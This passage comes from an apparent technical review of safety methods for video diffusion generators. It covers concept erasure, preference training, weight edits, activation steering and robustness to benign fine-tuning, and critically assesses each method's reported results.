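| Without the frame gate | 4.2% | 8.5 | 183 |
| One shared adapter, no router | 1.8% | 0.9 | 729 |
| Without the key and value edit | 17.1% | 8.2 | 225 |

Removing the frame gate improved the mean slightly but tripled the gap. The average presence in each clip's worst frame, which is the mean plus the gap, rose from 7.6% to 12.7%. A developer who looked only at the mean would have chosen the version with more visible lapses.

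Li, Deng and colleagues argue for separate adapters because the shared one did so much harm to unrelated videos, despite its low mean and small gap. But the shared adapter also had no router, so it affected every video, and this alone might account for much of the harm. Testing a shared adapter with a router would have separated the two explanations.

The evidence for the frame gate is less consistent than it appears in the table. Object presence was 7.5% and FVD was 220 when the gate received only the frame position, compared with 6.1% and 204 when it received only the denoising step. Both versions did worse on these two measures than FADE with no gate. It is hard to see why a gate with one input should do worse than no gate. There is only one result for each version, so chance differences between training runs may have contributed.

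Li, Deng and colleagues also report the gap only for versions of FADE. For VideoEraser and the other competitors, they show sample frames in which erased objects reappear, but do not say how often this happened. FADE clearly leaves less of the erased objects on average, but we cannot tell from these results whether its gap is smaller than that of other methods.

The adapters' similarity may also limit this method. About 78% of the total squared size of their changes lies in a component they all share. When a prompt activates several adapters, these shared changes add up, much as they probably did when Wang and colleagues combined adapters in PoseGuard. The router avoids most of this problem by keeping few adapters active, and the tests with two erased objects went well. A long prompt that activates five or six adapters would be a harder test.

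### Subtracting a movement during generation

A person kicking a door and a person standing in front of it may look the same in most frames. To remove only the kick, Liu and Zhang first looked for the part of Wan2.1 that represents a movement. They tried blanking the verb in cross-attention, which clearly weakened pushing and biting but had almost no effect on punching. They also suppressed the signals that encode each frame's position in time. This made the videos nearly static and removed even the camera movement, so Liu and Zhang decided to work with the text.

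They then fine-tuned the cross-attention layers with ESD to erase six movements, one at a time. The training loss fell by about 97%, but only three of the movements became weaker, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed this failure. One explanation they suggest is that classifier-free guidance amplifies whatever influence the verb still has.

Liu and Zhang therefore developed MUTE, which trains nothing and leaves the weights unchanged. At each denoising step, the network makes one prediction for the full prompt $c$ and another for a version $\tilde{c}$, in which an average of all the prompt's vectors replaces those for the verb. The difference estimates what the verb contributes:

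$$d_t=v_\theta(x_t,c,t)-v_\theta(x_t,\tilde{c},t)$$

The program subtracts this contribution before it applies classifier-free guidance:

$$v_{\text{erased}}=v_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\alpha\,M_t\odot d_t$$

The mask $M_t$ is the size of $d_t$ at each location divided by its largest size anywhere in the video. Where the verb's influence is a tenth of its maximum, the mask is 0.1 and the correction is a hundredth of its maximum. Liu and Zhang set the strength $\alpha$ to 5 because a verb's meaning also spreads to the vectors for other words. The extra prediction makes generation about 47% slower.

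MUTE activates only when the prompt contains the listed verb, so a user can avoid the safeguard by describing the movement in other words. MUTE also cannot distinguish a violent kick from a harmless one. In one of Liu and Zhang's examples, a child who was kicking autumn leaves ends up standing still.

The evaluation of MUTE covered 20 movements, with up to three prompts for each. The motion score comes from X-CLIP, a network that matches videos with text, and is higher when the movement is present. On Wan2.1-1.3B, MUTE reduced the score by 1.24 on average, compared with 1.09 for VideoEraser, 0.50 for T2VUnlearning and 0.33 for ESD. It beat VideoEraser on 14 of the 20 movements. On CogVideoX-2B, MUTE reduced the average score only from 0.90 to 0.61, and the score rose for six movements, including shooting.

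A further experiment casts doubt on the motion score. On five movements, MUTE lowered the score by 1.84, while subtracting a random change of the same size lowered it by 1.19. Liu and Zhang reasonably conclude that the verb's direction matters. But the random change contained no information about the movement and still produced a reduction almost two thirds as large, so merely disturbing the video apparently lowers the score too.

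The claim that MUTE preserves the scene is also hard to reconcile with the measurements. On Wan2.1, its output had an average SSIM of 0.31 and an LPIPS of 0.69 compared with the unmodified videos, and both values indicate a large change. Some change is unavoidable when a person stops kicking, but the random change altered the videos less, with an SSIM of 0.51.

Human judgement supports MUTE more strongly. Seventeen volunteers compared it with VideoEraser on one video for each movement, without knowing which was which. MUTE received 57.9% of the votes for suppressing the movement and VideoEraser 12.1%, with the rest judged similar. For visual quality, MUTE received 82.4% and VideoEraser 7.6%. The volunteers did not judge whether the movement had disappeared completely or whether the scene was still the same.

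### Training one movement to become another

Rudnik and colleagues' method, FOMO, trains LoRA adapters on HunyuanVideo with pairs of prompts, such as "A video of a person running" and "A video of a person walking". The adapters work without a router, so a developer could add them to the original matrices and publish a single set of weights.

To find the movement, they use the model's attention heads, which process the video in parallel and respond to different features. In each block, they choose the five heads whose output differs most between frames relative to the variation within a frame. For every frame, each head identifies the location that best matches the word "running", and the program marks other locations with similar features. The result is a mask $M$ with values from 0 to 1, which sets the training target:

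$$H^{*}=H(c)+\alpha M\odot\left[H(c')-H(c)\right]$$

Here $H(c)$ and $H(c')$ are the original model's attention outputs for the running and walking prompts, and $\alpha=5$. Where the mask is 0, the target is the running output. Where the mask is 0.2, the target is the walking output. Where the mask is 1, the target is five times as far from the running output as the walking output is, so training pushes the most relevant parts of the video well past the walking output.

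A second loss preserves the scene by keeping the value vectors outside the mask close to their original values. It applies only at the first denoising step, when the layout begins to form. Rudnik and colleagues measured its effect on one set of nudity prompts. The replacement loss alone reduced the share of unsafe videos from 80% to 4%. Adding the preservation loss raised that share to 26%, but it also raised similarity to the original scene from 0.54 to 0.68. A developer who cares more about suppression than about the background might reasonably leave out the preservation loss.

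For movement, they trained a separate adapter for each of six actions and used a vision-language model to judge the videos. The last column, from VBench, gives the share of clips with substantial movement of any kind.

| Movement | Replacement | Videos with the original movement, before and after | Clips with substantial movement, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Walking | 100% → 20% | 90% → 70% |
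| Jumping | Standing still | 85% → 0% | 85% → 10% |
| Dancing | Standing still | 100% → 10% | 75% → 30% |
| Fighting | Talking calmly | 95% → 0% | 90% → 55% |
| Brandishing a knife | Holding a knife down | 100% → 45% | 85% → 55% |
| Sticking out the tongue | Keeping the mouth closed | 100% → 0% | 15% → 20% |

On average, the share of videos with the original movement fell from 96.7% to 12.5%. The figures for individual movements are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 videos per movement. The knife was the hardest case, possibly because the replacement differs only in how the person holds the knife.

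The scenes changed less than with MUTE. Average LPIPS was 0.35, and similarity to the original scene was 0.70. This comparison is only rough because the two methods ran on different generators with mostly different movements. Rudnik and colleagues did not test any competing method on movement.

The videos also became calmer overall, as expected when standing still replaces jumping. But the adapters are active for every prompt, and Rudnik and colleagues report no test of other movements after the erasure, so it is unclear whether the model can still show someone dancing or climbing stairs.

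## Preference training, direct weight edits and steering

Most of the erasure methods described so far need a named target and a training run. A developer can instead train the model on people's judgements of which of two outputs is safer, or calculate new weights with a formula. A third option is steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the network's internal signals while it generates a video.

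### Learning from pairs of outputs

Preference training starts from two outputs for the same prompt, one of which people or a program judged safer. This suits harms that are hard to name, because an annotator only has to compare two videos. A common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. *SafeVid* (2025), which trains models that answer questions about videos, uses this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

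The input is $c$, the preferred output is $y_w$ and the rejected output is $y_l$. The model being trained produces an output $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid c)$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the trained model moves from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Suppose $\beta=1$. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5\approx0.69$. If training makes the safe output twice as likely and the unsafe one half as likely, the expression in brackets becomes $\log 4$, and the loss falls to $-\log 0.8\approx0.22$. But the loss would be the same if the safe output became half as likely and the unsafe one an eighth as likely. The loss can therefore fall even when the model becomes less likely to produce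 the safe output.

A diffusion model does not output the probability of a finished video, so researchers use its denoising errors instead. Training should improve the network's noise predictions, relative to the frozen copy's, more for the preferred video than for the rejected one.

### SafeSora and the trouble with refusals

In *SafeSora*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a preference dataset for video generators. It contains 14,711 prompts, 57,333 generated videos and 51,691 comparisons by human annotators. About 45% of the prompts came from real users, and the researchers wrote the rest, partly by adapting prompts for image generators. Almost half of all the prompts could lead to a harmful video.

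Annotators first checked each video against 12 categories of harm, such as violence and racial discrimination. They then chose the safer of two videos and, separately, the more helpful one. They judged each video together with its prompt, because a video that looks harmless on its own may be harmful as a response to a particular prompt.

For potentially harmful prompts, 53% of the helpfulness choices contradicted the safety choices, which would make sense if the more helpful video is the one that shows the harmful thing the user requested. Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the annotators with GPT-4o. Its judgements matched the annotators' well on whether a video was harmful but poorly on which of two videos was better, so Dai and colleagues concluded that human comparisons were still necessary.

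They then used the data to train a video generator by best-of-N fine-tuning rather than DPO. They trained one model to predict the helpfulness choices, which agreed with annotators in 65% of comparisons, and another to predict the safety choices, which agreed in 72%. For each prompt, they generated several videos, ranked them by a weighted sum of the two models' scores, and trained the generator on the top-ranked one. They applied the same procedure to a language model that rewrites prompts before generation.

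The videos became clearly more helpful, but Dai and colleagues say the change in safety was not pronounced. The weighted sum may partly explain this, because for many harmful prompts its two component scores are highest for different videos. Best-of-N training is also limited to what the generator already produces, so if all the videos for a prompt are violent, the selected one will be too.

Dai and colleagues add that a refusal is hard to define for a video generator. Preference pairs can teach a model that one video is safer than another, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a good response to an entirely unacceptable request.

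### Safety adapters for image generators

*AlignGuard* applies DPO to safety in image generators. Its preference pairs come from CoProV2, a synthetic dataset of harmful and safe images with matching text, so the training does not depend on human comparisons. *AlignGuard* trains several LoRA adapters, called "safety experts", each of which steers the generator away from particular safety-related concepts. It then merges them into one adapter.

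According to the paper, this removes seven times as many harmful concepts as the methods it was compared with. The figure measures how many concepts the method can cover, not how completely it removes each one. But it suggests that combining adapters doesn't have to fail as it did in PoseGuard. The two methods also use different training data, so the way they merge adapters may not fully explain the different results.

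Preference training also works on video generators, but the examples closest to AlignGuard either don't target safety or don't train the generator itself. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) uses DPO to improve quality, with real videos as the preferred examples and edited versions of them as the rejected ones, which avoids having to generate and rank videos. *VPO* (2025) includes safety among its preferences, but it trains a language model that rewrites the user's prompt and leaves the video generator's weights unchanged.

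SafeSora could supply the training pairs for a video version of AlignGuard, but its videos come from generators from 2023 and early 2024. A current model trained to imitate the safer video in each pair might also learn its poor quality. A developer would probably do better to generate new pairs with the model being trained.

### A direction for unwanted content

*Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to change a generator's weights without training it. The method uses five pairs of prompts for each category of harm, and the prompts in each pair differ only in the unwanted content. In one pair, one prompt is for two iPhones on a table and the other is for two generic smartphones. In the pairs for pornography, the only difference is the word "naked".

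They run the prompts through the generator and record the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, at a chosen layer. If $u_i$ is the activation for the unsafe prompt in pair $i$ and $s_i$ is the one for the safe prompt, the average difference over $N$ pairs is

$$r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i-s_i)$$

They call $r$ a refusal vector, a term from research on language models, where a single direction can control whether a model refuses a request. The name is slightly misleading here because $r$ represents the unwanted content and the video generator never refuses a request.

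Subtracting $r$ from every activation would disturb harmless videos as well. Facchiano and colleagues therefore subtract only the part of an activation $x$ that points along $r$:

$$\tilde{x}=x-\lambda\,\frac{x^{\top}r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

For example, let $r=(3,\,4)$, $x=(2,\,1)$ and $\lambda=1$. Then $x^{\top}r=10$ and $\lVert r\rVert^2=25$, so the correction is $0.4\times(3,\,4)=(1.2,\,1.6)$. Subtracting it from $x$ gives $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, which has no component along $r$. An activation already at right angles to $r$, such as $(4,\,-3)$, stays the same.

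The next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. Since the correction is also a matrix multiplication, the developer can combine the two:

$$W\tilde{x}=W\left(I-\lambda\,\frac{rr^{\top}}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\right)x=\tilde{W}x$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The developer calculates $\tilde{W}$ once and saves it in place of $W$, so the model file stays the same size and generation takes no longer.

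The direction for pornography may overlap with the one for "woman". To separate them, Facchiano and colleagues use contrastive principal component analysis, which finds directions along which the unsafe-safe differences vary a lot but the activations for neutral prompts vary little. They keep 100 such directions and project $r$ onto them before calculating $\tilde{W}$.

On pornography prompts, the plain vector reduced the share of unsafe videos from 44.7% to 18.0%, and the refined one to 13.4%, so the simple average accounted for most of the reduction. It is unclear what the 100 directions represent. The formulas use one difference for each of the five pairs, and five vectors can vary along at most four directions once their mean is subtracted, so at least 96 of the directions must reflect something other than variation between the pairs.

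### Results of the weight edit

Facchiano and colleagues tested the edit on Open-Sora with prompts from Miao and colleagues' T2VSafetyBench and used GPT-4o to judge the frames. They compared the edit with NullSCE, which erases concepts from video generators by fine-tuning.

| Share of unsafe videos | Unmodified Open-Sora | NullSCE | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright and trademarks | 73.0% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
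| Pornography | 44.7% | 23.0% | 13.4% |
| Dangerous sequences of actions | 41.8% | 22.0% | 9.1% |
| Gore | 74.9% | not reported | 5.3% |
| Public figures | 10.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% |

Across the four categories with results for both methods, an average of 25.5% of videos were unsafe with NullSCE and 14.4% with the refusal vector. On ZeroScope, an older generator, the edit reduced the average share of unsafe videos across five categories from 68.1% to 9.9%.

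Sample videos suggest that the edit extends beyond the five pairs. The pairs for public figures name Barack Obama and Serena Williams, among others, but the edit also changed the face in a video of Queen Elizabeth II. In a video of a toddler on a high window ledge, it added a window frame and a railing.

FVD barely changed, from 164.5 to 160.4 on Open-Sora and from 69.4 to 69.0 on ZeroScope. But Facchiano and colleagues report these scores by category of harm, so the scores appear to come from videos made from harmful prompts. They provide little evidence about whether a prompt for a beach scene or a red can still produces the same video as before.

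Combining several vectors shows some of their side effects. On a smaller set of prompts, the copyright vector alone reduced the share of copyright violations from 69% to 41%, and adding the vectors for the other four categories reduced it to 8%. Vectors for content such as nudity or gore therefore also change how the model draws logos, which makes them less specific than the method intends. With all five vectors, FVD rose from 221 to 579 on the prompts for dangerous actions, but by no more than about a fifth in the other categories.

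Facchiano and colleagues also applied UCE, a formula-based edit for image generators, to ZeroScope's text encoder. On sexual prompts, it left 8.9% of videos unsafe, about the same as the refusal vector's 9.1%, but its FVD was worse, at 103 compared with 64. The UCE result comes from their own adaptation, and they describe the original method as unsuited to video.

Facchiano and colleagues report that the calculation takes 0.4 GPU-hours and costs about one dollar, and estimate that fine-tuning Open-Sora on 25,000 labelled clips would take roughly 1,000 GPU-hours. That comparison exaggerates the saving, because erasure by fine-tuning does not need 25,000 clips. T2VUnlearning, for example, took Ye and colleagues about two hours on one graphics card. Facchiano and colleagues also call the change irreversible, but they do not try to retrain the edited model in their main experiments.

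### Steering hidden states with REINS

Kundu and colleagues also look for a direction inside the network, but their method, REINS, applies it while the model runs. They generate videos from 500 prompts, use a classifier to label each video safe or unsafe, and record the network's hidden states (the activations at the output of each transformer block). The method does not require a list of concepts or matched pairs of prompts.

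For each video and layer, the method averages the hidden state over all positions in the video and over the first half of the denoising steps. Supervised principal component analysis then finds the direction $\delta$ along which these averages depend most strongly on the labels. With only two labels, $\delta$ is the average for safe videos minus the average for unsafe ones, scaled to length 1.

During generation, the program adds this direction to the hidden state $h$ at one layer:

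$$\tilde{h}=h+\lambda\delta$$

The program makes this addition at every position in the video, but only during the first half of the denoising steps. It then rescales each channel to its original size, because the addition alone can distort colours. With classifier-free guidance, the program steers both predictions, since steering only one lowers video quality.

The best layer to steer is about halfway through the network, for example block 15 of 30 in Wan2.1. In the early layers, the network has not yet combined its inputs into a representation of the scene. The later the layer, the more clearly its hidden states separate safe videos from unsafe ones, but near the end too few layers remain to turn the change into a coherent safe video. Kundu and colleagues also applied their method to the noisy latent. A weak push made no visible difference, and a strong one reduced the video to noise or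 a single colour.

REINS was tested on nine open-weight generators with prompts from SafeSora and SafeWatch-Bench, another collection of unsafe material. The last two columns of the table show how often an automated judge preferred the steered video's visual quality to the original's, so 50% means no difference.

| Generator | SafeSora: videos rated safe | SafeWatch: videos rated safe | SafeSora: visual quality | SafeWatch: visual quality |
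|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56% → 92% | 29% → 54% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 45% → 60% | 30% → 39% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 52% → 72% | 24% → 44% | 51.5% | 46.5% |
| Mochi-1 | 41% → 62% | 44% → 50% | 49.0% | 55.5% |
| Allegro | 51% → 65% | 32% → 43% | 25.5% | 45.5% |
| LTX-Video | 75% → 99% | 46% → 74% | 62.5% | 36.0% |
| CogVideoX-5B, from an image | 47% → 70% | 8% → 30% | 20.0% | 59.0% |
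| LTX-Video, from an image | 50% → 77% | 6% → 58% | 12.0% | 38.0% |
| Wan2.2-5B, from an image | 44% → 65% | 3% → 18% | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| Average | 51% → 74% | 25% → 46% | 38.9% | 47.4% |

Every generator became safer on both sets of prompts, which is good evidence that REINS does not depend on one design. But on average, a quarter of the SafeSora videos and more than half of the SafeWatch videos were still unsafe. REINS is better at reducing risk in general than at blocking particular content.

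Kundu and colleagues describe visual quality as competitive, which is fair for most of the text-to-video generators. For the image-to-video generators, the judge preferred the steered SafeSora videos in only 12% to 20% of comparisons. Results for motion were better, with average preference rates of 49% and 62%.

Kundu and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to find the direction and to grade the results, so REINS's scores might only reflect a fit to that classifier. To check this, they also graded the videos with a classifier trained on the other dataset and found the same pattern, including the peak at half depth.

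REINS adds the same $\lambda\delta$ for every prompt, whether it asks for a birthday party or a beheading, while the refusal vector only changes activations that point partly along $r$. Kundu and colleagues report no separate quality scores for ordinary prompts, so the effect of REINS on the quality of harmless videos is unknown.

Kundu and colleagues call the method training-free because it does not train the generator. But it does require a trained safety classifier, and theirs was trained on human labels such as those in SafeSora. The right strength varies widely, from $\lambda=5$ for Wan2.1 to 410 for the image-to-video version of CogVideoX-5B. They offer a formula for estimating it from the size of the hidden states and their alignment with $\delta$. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the whole procedure, including evaluation, takes less than 24 hours on one GPU.

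### Changing the prompt or the attention layers

SAFREE finds the tokens in the encoded prompt that relate to unsafe content and suppresses them before they influence the video. Facchiano and colleagues found that it reduced the average share of unsafe ZeroScope videos from 68.1% to 43.1%, a much smaller reduction than their own edit achieved. Suppressing tokens probably does little when the harm comes from a combination of ordinary words.

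VideoEraser also adjusts the encoded prompt, but then steers the denoising steps away from the concept. The added steering may help explain why VideoEraser came closest to FADE when Li, Deng and colleagues erased objects from Wan2.1.

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Concepts to Interactions*, try to suppress harmful relations instead of single concepts. A knife is harmless when a man slices bread with it and harmful when he stabs somebody, so a method that erases knives also ruins the cooking scene. Their method, Dynamic Graph Semantic Recomposition (DGSR), freezes the generator and trains a small network to run alongside it.

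At selected denoising steps and layers, the program divides the prompt into phrases and uses the generator's attention scores to find where each phrase appears in the half-finished video. It strongly links phrases that appear close together. The small network uses the phrases and links to predict how strongly to suppress the relation between each pair of phrases. If the highest predictions pass a threshold, the program weakens the phrases involved and reduces their influence on the parts of the video where they interact. Otherwise, the attention layer works as usual.

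The small network learns from pairs of prompts that have the same people and objects but differ in one action, like the two scenes with the knife. Its last stage of training brings the generator's prediction for the unsafe prompt close to the original prediction for the safe one. Another loss keeps predictions for harmless prompts unchanged.

| Frames flagged as unsafe | Unmodified | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning | DGSR |
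|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora, nudity | 58.3% | 31.7% | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Open-Sora, gore | 61.4% | 44.7% | 30.8% | 24.9% |
| Wan2.2-5B, nudity | 59.5% | 52.7% | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Wan2.2-5B, gore | 66.4% | 61.2% | 50.5% | 26.0% |

These figures come from one of the two prompt sets. Across both, Gong and colleagues report 41.2% fewer unsafe frames than with the strongest competing method in each test. Most of the gain comes from Wan2.2, where the reduction works out to about 53%, compared with 14% on Open-Sora. In one of the Open-Sora tests, T2VUnlearning did slightly better than their method.

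The score for the main subject's consistency across frames fell by less than one point on both generators. The threshold wrongly activated the safeguard for 12.6% of harmless samples on Wan2.2 and for none on Open-Sora. The best evidence that DGSR can tell a harmful use of an object from a harmless one comes from an image generator, FLUX. In 70.4% of the cases Gong and colleagues selected, where FLUX had drawn both the harmful action and the objects involved, DGSR removed the action and kept the objects. Generating an image with DGSR took 5.1 seconds, compared with about 3.5 for most of the fine-tuned models, and Gong and colleagues give no equivalent figures for video.

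### What each method costs and where it is stored

| Method | What the developer needs | Preparation | Evidence on other videos | Where the protection is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Pairs with safety judgements | 51,691 human comparisons for SafeSora, synthetic pairs for AlignGuard | More helpful videos in SafeSora's test | Weights, or an adapter the developer can merge into them |
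| Refusal vector | Five pairs of prompts per category, plus neutral prompts | 0.4 GPU-hours | FVD steady, but apparently on harmful prompts | Weights |
| REINS | 500 prompts and a trained safety classifier | Under 24 GPU-hours for a small model | No scores for ordinary prompts | Code |
| SAFREE and VideoEraser | A description of the concept | No training | Some loss of quality or accuracy in other researchers' tests | Code |
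| DGSR | Labelled prompts and safe-unsafe pairs | Three stages of training | Up to 12.6% false alarms | An extra network and code |

The methods can't be similarly ranked by their suppression figures, because the researchers used different generators, prompts and judges. Neither Kundu and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues compared their method with the refusal vector. Facchiano and colleagues' results are impressive for so little work, but they cover only two generators, Open-Sora and ZeroScope. Testing the refusal vector on Wan2.1 would be especially useful, because T2VUnlearning was much less effective on that generator than on the ones its designers chose.

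The distinction between weights and code matters a great deal for an open-weight model, because users can delete steering code as easily as a filter. It hardly matters for a hosted service, where steering may even be the better choice because the operator can quickly change its strength or switch it off if it causes a false alarm.

A developer might be able to train a steering rule into the weights. Erasure by negative guidance already trains the network to make predictions that the original model needs extra calculations to produce. The same training could use REINS's steered predictions as targets, along with ordinary predictions for harmless prompts. Kundu and colleagues do not try this, and the trained model would still produce any unsafe videos that steering fails to prevent.

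## What safety training does to the pretrained weights

A model that stops producing nudity after safety training may have lost the ability to generate it, or may have kept the ability but no longer have prompts that trigger it. A user who types ordinary requests would see no difference, but the difference matters to a developer who publishes the weights, because further training could restore any ability that remains in them.

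### Deletion and blocking

Some methods, by design, can only block content, not remove the model's ability to generate it. Buster leaves the image-generating network unchanged, and T2VUnlearning adds adapters while keeping the original weights frozen.

The effect of safety training on the weights is less obvious when it changes the denoising network itself, as in ESD and the fully fine-tuned version of PoseGuard. In a very simplified network, let $a$ be how strongly a prompt activates an internal feature for nudity and $b$ how strongly that feature affects the picture, so that the total effect is $ab$. With $a=b=1$, the effect is 1. Setting $a$ to 0 removes the effect but leaves $b$ at 1. If later training happens to raise $a$ to 0.5, half the effect returns, even though that training taught the model nothing about nudity. A loss that measures only the output is the same whether training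 sets only $a$ to 0 or both numbers.

The strictest standard for deletion is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material. A developer could retrain this model and the model with the concept erased on a few examples of the concept, then compare how fast they learn it. If the erased model learns much faster, it probably retained much of the concept. Training a video generator from scratch for this comparison usually costs too much.

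An easier way to test whether a concept was removed from the weights or only blocked is to continue training the erased model on unrelated data. If the concept returns, it must still have been in the weights, because the new data cannot have supplied it. A concept that returns when the user rephrases the prompt or supplies a photograph is also evidence of blocking, though the photograph may itself contain some of the missing content.

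These tests can show that a concept survived but not that it is gone, because a model that passes them all may still be able to generate the concept in a way nobody tried.

### Why related concepts change first

Fine-tuning can also remove abilities the developer wanted to keep, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network uses the same parameters for many tasks, while the training loss usually covers only the new one.

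A single layer is enough to show which abilities are most at risk. Suppose the layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and training tries to move its output for a concept $c$ towards a target $y$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error $\lVert Wc-y\rVert^2$, with step size $\eta$, changes the layer's output for any other input $p$ by

$$\Delta W\,p=-2\eta\,(c^{\top}p)\,(Wc-y)$$

If both vectors have length 1, $c^{\top}p$ is their cosine similarity. Suppose the vector for "beagle" has a similarity of 0.8 with "spaniel" and 0.1 with "teapot". A step that erases beagles moves the output for spaniels 80% as far as the output for beagles, and the output for teapots 10% as far. This is only a rough guide, because real networks have many layers and are not linear. But it fits what happened to Tokyo Tower when Liu and Tan erased the Eiffel Tower, and to other celebrities when Ye and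 colleagues erased one celebrity.

The usual remedy is a loss term for harmless examples, such as T2VUnlearning's preservation term.

T2VUnlearning reduced the share of CogVideoX-2B's frames that showed an erased object from 56.2% to 7.4%, but an automated score for image quality also fell, from 0.55 to 0.39 on average. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* attributes this drop to catastrophic forgetting. When the erased object was a garbage truck, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.23. On the larger Wan2.2-5B, the average score fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, and the paper suggests that training that changes the whole model does more damage to small models.

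These figures are weaker evidence of forgetting than they seem. The scores appear to come from prompts that name the erased object, so they may mainly measure whatever the model generated in its place. Testing whether the model forgot other things would require prompts for those things.

### Matching a concept to a layer

If some layers represent a concept more separately than others, a change at those layers should do less harm to neighbouring concepts. The same study, from May 2026, tests this with a method called CLEAR. The layers it tests are the text encoder's blocks, not the denoising network's, and all the generator's weights stay frozen.

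CLEAR begins with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a stunt performer over a desert with and without a parachute. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features of which most are zero, processes the encoder's activations for these prompts. Each feature $i$ then gets a score for how specific it is to the concept:

$$m_i=1-\frac{f_i^{\text{neg}}}{\max_k f_k^{\text{neg}}}$$

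Here $f_i^{\text{neg}}$ is the feature's activation on prompts without the concept. If three features have activations of 4, 1 and 0 on those prompts, their scores are 0, 0.75 and 1. During generation, the program multiplies each feature's current activation by its score, converts the result back into an ordinary activation and subtracts ten times that amount. The feature most active on prompts without the concept is left unchanged because its score is 0.

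CLEAR starts by giving every block an equal probability of being chosen. Training raises the probability of blocks where activity specific to the concept is large compared with shared activity, until one block dominates. The whole procedure takes about two hours per concept on one H100 processor.

| Frames showing the erased concept | Unmodified | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
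| Wan2.2-5B, ten objects | 61.8% | 28.1% | 24.5% | 12.8% |
| CogVideoX-2B, ten objects | 56.2% | 14.6% | 7.4% | 7.1% |
| Wan2.2-5B, nudity | 67.3% | 48.7% | 18.6% | 11.1% |
| CogVideoX-2B, nudity | 56.1% | 35.2% | 19.6% | 14.6% |

CLEAR did best in every row, though its lead over T2VUnlearning on CogVideoX objects was negligible. CLEAR also had better image quality on CogVideoX, at 0.47.

The study calls it "lazy erasure" when a method leaves the target largely intact because the change is too weak or too cautious. Its example is the parachute, which still appeared in 57.0% of Wan2.2's frames after T2VUnlearning and 18.4% after CLEAR. But T2VUnlearning did better than CLEAR on golf balls, reducing them from 100% to 0.8%, while it barely affected gas pumps. One would expect such uneven results if a fixed set of layers suits some concepts better than others. They could also mean that some concepts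 need a stronger change.

In the experiments that applied CLEAR to one block at a time, the results depended on the block's depth. The table gives some results for nudity on Wan2.2. The last column measures how well the video matches the whole prompt, so some decline is unavoidable when the prompt asks for nudity.

| Block | Frames showing nudity | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 67.3% | 23.1 |
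| 4 | 5.1% | 7.1 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 5.0 |
| 14 | 1.5% | 7.4 |
| 18 | 32.9% | 19.3 |
| 22 | 28.0% | 18.5 |

Early and middle blocks removed nearly all the nudity but also most of the remaining scene, while later blocks preserved much more of both. This agrees with the results of a simple classifier trained to detect nudity from each block's activations. Its error rate fell from about 4.5% in the early blocks to 0.5% in the last ones, so the encoder seems to separate nudity from other content gradually.

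There is less evidence that CLEAR finds the best block. For English springers, it chose block 2, although a manual search found complete erasure at block 12. For nudity, removing the loss that rewards separation left slightly less nudity than the full method (9.4% compared with 10.9%) but lowered image quality. Block 18 left about 11% in the main experiment but 32.9% in the comparison of blocks, and the study does not explain the difference.

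CLEAR blocks a concept without deleting it, because the denoising network never changes. To apply its findings to an in-weight safeguard, a developer would have to fine-tune only the chosen block and test whether the same pattern holds.

### Safety after harmless fine-tuning

The easier test of deletion is further training on unrelated data, which ordinary users also do often when they adapt a downloaded model to a visual style, a product or a language. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark around this benign fine-tuning. The paper first appeared in November 2025 and has since been revised. All the models it tests generate still images.

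The threat model has an "unintentional attacker", who may be a user or a company that adapts models for customers. The attacker does not know which concepts the developer suppressed and does not want them back. The training data contains nothing harmful, and the training procedure is standard. For example, someone might take a model whose developer suppressed nudity and train it on classical sculpture or beach photography.

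The benchmark measures the change with a harmfulness score $h$, which runs from 0 to 100 and comes from two automated classifiers. The drift is the score after fine-tuning minus the score before, on the same set of harmful prompts:

$$\Delta_h=h_{\text{after}}-h_{\text{before}}$$

The robustness score is then

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_h}}$$

A model whose safety doesn't change has a drift of 0 and scores 0.5. A one-point rise in harmfulness lowers the score to 0.27, and a one-point drop raises it to 0.73. A score near 1 means the model became safer during fine-tuning.

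Alam and colleagues combine this robustness score with scores for safety before fine-tuning, agreement with the prompt and image quality. They use the harmonic mean, which one low score pulls down sharply. ESD on Stable Diffusion 2.1, for example, scored 0.94 for safety, 0.98 for prompt agreement and 0.95 for quality, but only 0.31 for robustness after training in other languages. The ordinary average of these is 0.79, and the harmonic mean is 0.63. Because of the robustness formula, a model with no drift and perfect marks on the other three scores gets only 0.8, and can exceed that only if harmless training makes it safer.

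In their main experiments, Alam and colleagues applied eleven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then trained the resulting models on about 5,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. They did this in three ways, training the whole denoising network, only its cross-attention layers, or LoRA adapters of rank 8.

| Erasure method | Robustness after full fine-tuning | After cross-attention training | After LoRA training |
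|---|---|---|---|
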